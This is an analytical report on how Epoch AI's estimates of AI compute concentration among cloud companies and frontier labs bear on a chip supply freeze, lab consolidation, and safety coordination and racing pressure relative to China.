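Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five leading AI developers used less than half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users but own very little of the hardware they run on. The estimates below are also for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

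| Lab | Compute it used | Compute its parent company owned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | about 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | most of what it used |

After a cutoff, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer grow by signing contracts for chips that don't exist yet, so they could grow only by taking chips from someone else. Google could give DeepMind up to three times as much compute without buying any chips, equal to about 15 months of normal growth, and Meta could roughly double its lab's compute. Both companies would have to take that compute from their other businesses. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, Epoch AI reports, and much of the rest runs products such as recommender systems.

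Companies that rent their chips would also depend on their competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both run frontier labs of their own. Its contracts would protect it until they expired, but then Google or SpaceX could keep the chips or charge far more. Companies that rent are also more exposed to the military's priority orders.

OpenAI and Anthropic might keep most of their compute in a shortage. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own many chips and make money by renting them out, so they want customers with large revenues. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI would be at greater risk because it relies on investors to cover its losses.

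Frontier research would therefore probably end up in fewer labs, mostly because smaller ones would fail and no new ones could start. A newcomer that wanted a million H100-equivalents would need 2.5 percent of the world's stock, all of it already in use. Some concentration would happen in peacetime too. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest users start with 20 percent of world compute, grow a third faster than everyone else and have about 80 percent within five years. A freeze in chip supply could slow that trend, because the two companies would have to outbid existing users for every additional chip.

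The government could concentrate research much faster by merging labs. If it had given OpenAI all the compute that the five labs used at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had 3.5 times as much as it did. The forum simulation assumes a factor of 2.5.

### What this would do to alignment

A few large developers could agree more easily on how to test models or when to hold one back, because fewer pairs of rivals might distrust each other. Three labs have only three such pairs, compared with ten among five labs. Inspectors would also have fewer clusters to visit, and with no new chips arriving, a company would find it harder to build a hidden one. If the five big cloud companies cooperated, they could enforce an agreement on most of the world's AI compute. But fewer safety teams would check one another's work. A single merged project would need no agreement with domestic rivals, but a mistake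 by its leaders could go uncorrected, especially if the government kept the research secret.

Agreement among American labs would last only as long as they felt safe from China. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favor tight export controls think the United States can safely pace its own AI development only if China slows down too. A war would slow China less than the United States, at least in getting new chips.

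Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much research speed the leader could give up without falling behind. With equal labor and 7.3 times as much compute, American research would run about 2.4 times as fast as Chinese research, so American labs could give up more than half of their speed and still keep pace. They could give up about 39 percent with three times as much compute, and only 7 to 16 percent at the 2030 ratios in the table. The proposed 25 percent minimum for safety reduces the example lab's research speed by at least 16 percent. American labs could easily accept that loss early in a shortage, but it could use up their whole lead by 2030. These figures treat each country's compute as one pool and ignore copying, which would shrink the lead.

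A shrinking lead would probably put more pressure on labs to cut safety delays than to cut safety budgets. A lab that dropped its safety research would speed up by only a few percent, but one that skipped three months of testing before using a new model would gain three months. If its lead was six months, its managers would notice that difference immediately.

Whether easier coordination or fear of China had more effect would depend mostly on the length of the halt, because China's production could hardly change the balance in two years but might in four. It would also depend on whether China could keep equipping memory factories under an embargo, how soon plants in Arizona and South Korea could produce packaged AI chips, and whether American labs could stop their best models from being stolen or copied. These facts are hard to know in advance.

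American leaders would act on their beliefs about China, which might be wrong. Outsiders can check some of those beliefs. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's data center partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. If the agencies showed that China was still far behind, labs would have a stronger case for taking their time. If the agencies found a new cluster the size of Colossus 2, or couldn't tell, officials would probably press for speed.
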